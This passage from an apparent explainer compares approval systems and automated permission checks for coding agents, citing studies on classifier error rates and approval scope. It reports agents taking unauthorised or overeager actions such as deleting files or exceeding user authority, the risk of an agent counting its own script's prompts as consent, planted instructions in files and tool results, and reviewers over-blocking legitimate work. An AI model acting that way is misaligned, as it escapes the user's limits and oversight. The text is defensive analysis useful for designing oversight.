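The design also allows a system to reuse an earlier decision when the policy and the relevant context match exactly. *Guarded Commits* tested this on past decisions. Reuse would have avoided only 0.9 per cent of 33,056 code reviews. A rule that skipped reviews of documentation changes raised this to 8.5 per cent, and about 1 per cent of the skipped reviews would have had a different outcome. But in a test on 236,532 translated passages, a rule that skipped short, apparently low-risk passages disagreed with the human decision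 in roughly 63 per cent of the additional cases it skipped. A team should test such a rule on past decisions before using it to replace a reviewer.

The evidence for the design as a whole is limited. Its validator correctly sorted 999 artificial plans into sound and faulty ones, but the researchers wrote the plans and the faults themselves, and they haven't compared the design with an approval system in real use. A valid record also shows only that somebody approved this code, and the approval may have been a mistake.

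### Files behind the approved file

At deployment, the approver might look only at `deploy.yml`, the file that lists the commands to run. Those commands read other files, such as the server's permissions and settings. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often such files change while the approved one stays the same, using 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) from ordinary development in 20 public repositories.

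| What the approval covers | Commits that end the approval | Relevant commits it misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| The approved file only | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the task reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 0 |

Hossen calls the files a task is configured to read its authority set, $A$. An approval that covers a set of files $S$ is sound if $S \supseteq A$ and exact if $S = A$. An exact approval would have lapsed after about one commit in ten. An approval tied to one file would have survived 54.6 per cent of the commits that changed something the task reads.

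For a single deployment, the simplest solution is to approve one commit of the whole repository and deploy exactly that commit. Standing approvals, such as permission for an agent to run the same script for several weeks, need the narrower set of files. The harness should take that set from the deployment tool's record of its inputs or from a list the team keeps in the repository, not from the agent. When Hossen had Codex and Claude Code produce approval records, the hash was correct in 61 of 62, but the agents listed up to five different sets of files for the same task. Two records for an infrastructure deployment listed none of the infrastructure files.

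For the column drop, the important evidence is outside the repository. The approver may see that no program has read the column for 36 days, but a yearly export may read it an hour later. The program that holds the database password should repeat the query for recent reads just before it runs the command, and refuse to drop the column if the result has changed.

### When nobody answers or a run resumes

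When another program starts Claude Code in manual mode, there may be nobody to ask. Claude Code then denies any call that needs approval, unless a rule or another program approves it. It also denies an action when the automated check returns no verdict. In Codex, when the automated reviewer times out, the agent gets a separate message noting that the timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

During the conversion stage, the harness can deny a call and continue, since one blocked command needn't hold up the other files. At the merge, it should pause for approval instead. A tool call can time out before the approver answers, so the harness should save the request, end the call and continue from the saved state once an answer arrives.

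An approval given on Monday for a request made on Friday may no longer fit the facts. The adapter in *Guarded Commits* runs its checks when the merge happens, so a relevant change over the weekend blocks the merge. The adapter can also use a decision only once per transaction, which keeps a restarted run from using the same approval twice. Codex similarly limits overrides, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A user who overrules a refusal permits one retry of that exact action, and the automated reviewer, which can see the user's decision, checks the retry too.

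### Why a script's text is not consent

The payments workflow starts 801 subagents, and no user wrote their prompts. Each prompt takes the place of a user's message in the subagent's conversation, so a check limited to that conversation would wrongly treat it as the user's instruction. Suppose the user asked Claude to convert 400 files, and Claude wrote a script whose last prompt is "Drop the old column once the tests pass." Counting that prompt as the user's consent would let Claude authorise its own plan.

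Claude Code therefore marks prompts from a script as computed text, and the classifier in auto mode doesn't treat them as requests from the user. The user's approval of the script at launch doesn't necessarily cover these prompts. The user may have read only the names of the phases, and auto mode can start later scripts without asking for approval. During the run, a script can also insert text that nobody had read at launch, such as another subagent's result. Instructions planted in one of the 400 files could end up in a prompt this way.

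The drawback is that the classifier may block an action the user wanted if only the script mentions it. The user then has to give permission directly, and Anthropic requires the message to specify what makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch whose history the command will overwrite. The permission covers one action unless the user says it should last.

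In Claude Code, the classifier checks delegated work at three points. It reviews the task before a subagent starts, and then reviews the subagent's actions just as it does the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report. If this last review finds a problem, the agent that started the subagent still receives the report, with a warning at the top. The earlier checks matter more because the subagent has already acted by then.

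### Layers of approval

A layered system settles each action with the simplest means that can do so:

1. **Fixed rules** allow or block actions that the team can describe in advance. In the payments job, they would allow the test command and block access to the live password.
2. **A sandbox** limits what a command can reach. Each editor can change its own copy of the code but can't contact the database.
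3. **An automated check** judges actions that the rules leave open or that would cross the sandbox boundary, such as downloading the new library's documentation.
4. **A person** decides on actions that the rules reserve for human approval, and takes over when the check keeps refusing.

The merge, the deployment and the column drop should go straight from the first layer to the last, human review. Otherwise a person would see them only if the automated check flagged them.

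Claude Code's auto mode follows roughly this order. It first applies the allow, ask and deny rules. It then lets reads and most edits in the working directory go ahead without review, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. By default the classifier blocks production deployments, production database migrations and merges that no person has approved, but a specific enough message from the user can lift many of its blocks. It allows ordinary pushes to the main branch, so the payments team should also turn on the code host's protection for that branch.

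OpenAI's counterpart for Codex, called Auto-review, relies more on the sandbox. A second agent, instead of a person, reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, network access and outside tools | Actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly at the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, most tool calls and project instructions | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
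| After a refusal | The agent gets a reason and may try a safer route | The agent must find a clearly safer route or ask the user |
| After repeated refusals | A person takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Giving the reviewer more information can help it judge an action, but can also make it easier to manipulate. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier because they can contain planted instructions, and withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision. But without the results, the classifier may lack facts it needs, such as who owns the job that a command would cancel. Codex's reviewer receives the results and can look up missing facts, but this also exposes it to hostile text.

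*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's internal use with an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people faced 3 interruptions instead of 720. Auto-review would not have checked a harmful edit inside the sandbox, such as a changed refund test.

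### What the companies' error rates mean

In its first published test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of the overeager ones. Over 1,000 harmless actions, a rate of 0.4 per cent means four wrong blocks on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

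$$1 - 0.996^{1000} \approx 98\%$$

Wrong blocks are tolerable in a long run because each usually requires only one retry. But if the classifier keeps blocking a necessary step and no person is there to approve it, the work may remain unfinished.

The 17 per cent figure for missed actions is less certain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overeager ones. Adding a second stage, which rechecks the blocked actions more carefully, cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

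OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of real requests to leave the sandbox and caught 90.3 per cent of overeager actions in a synthetic test. OpenAI's approval rate covers only those requests, and invented overeager actions may be easier to recognise than real ones, so these figures don't show which product is better.

In production sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common under auto mode (2.4 per cent) than under manual approval (6.3 per cent). The sessions were from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded both the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

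This selection matters because the percentages leave out how many sessions were flagged. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged in manual mode and 4,000 in auto mode, the published rates would give 63 harmful manual sessions and 96 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would do worse overall. If the same number were flagged in each mode, auto mode would do much better. Anthropic doesn't publish how many were flagged, so the comparison can't show which mode leads to less harm overall.

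### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

Independent researchers found much higher error rates in tests that deliberately left the limits of a request unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that the classifier doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8 per cent of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues don't think these results contradict Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent, because the workloads were so different.

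In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out why these checks fail. They recorded the actions of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In 132 of 143 unauthorised actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

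They then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Product | Unauthorised actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The agents themselves also behaved better. When they repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none of the three proposed an unauthorised action.

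The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike a real user's instructions. Some errors remained even with clear rules. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them.

### Whether to trust an automated check

People who favour automated checks point out that a model doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier's catch rate stayed level through a session, while people's fell. Automated checks also reduce the number of prompts, which gives users less reason to turn protection off. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files most commonly involved users running Codex with neither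 the sandbox nor Auto-review. A check that misses 17 per cent of overeager actions is a large improvement for users who would otherwise have no check.

Critics answer that a tireless reviewer can make the same mistake every time. The agent and its reviewer often come from the same company, and in the version of Qwen Code that Yang and colleagues tested, they were the same model. Separate instructions and a shorter transcript may help, but a more capable reviewer model didn't. With one, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 unauthorised actions. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to complete the second stage of the review, which the product treats as a block. The number of harmless actions wrongly blocked also rose, from 23 to 134 of 224. Fixed rules and withheld credentials are a better safeguard against shared mistakes because they don't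 depend on a model's judgment.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security* raises the more fundamental objection that no model can infer a limit the user never expressed. Yang and colleagues' results largely support this but also suggest a partial answer, since one clear sentence removed most of the errors without requiring a person to approve each action. The survey also treats the absence of such model judges from 21 products as evidence that companies don't trust them. That argument is much weaker now that Claude Code and Codex both use one.

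The commercial interest behind the favourable evidence is a more serious concern, although Anthropic did involve outside testers. In a pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, changes to the classifier reduced the share of synthetic attacks it missed from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts per model to plant harmful instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about the check. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03 per cent of attempts succeeded with full access, compared with 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

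The independent results have a bias in the other direction, because the tasks were ambiguous by design. A team's own error rate will depend heavily on how clearly it states the limits. The payments team could put these in the user's message and repeat them in every subagent's prompt:

```
Change only the 400 listed files, and only in the assigned working copy.
Do not change the expected values in any test.
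Do not push, merge or deploy.
Do not connect to any database.
Use no credential that this task did not supply.
If a step seems to require an exception, stop and report it.
```

With these limits in place, an automated check is reasonable for routine commands in the conversion stage, where the team can restore anything that breaks. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.
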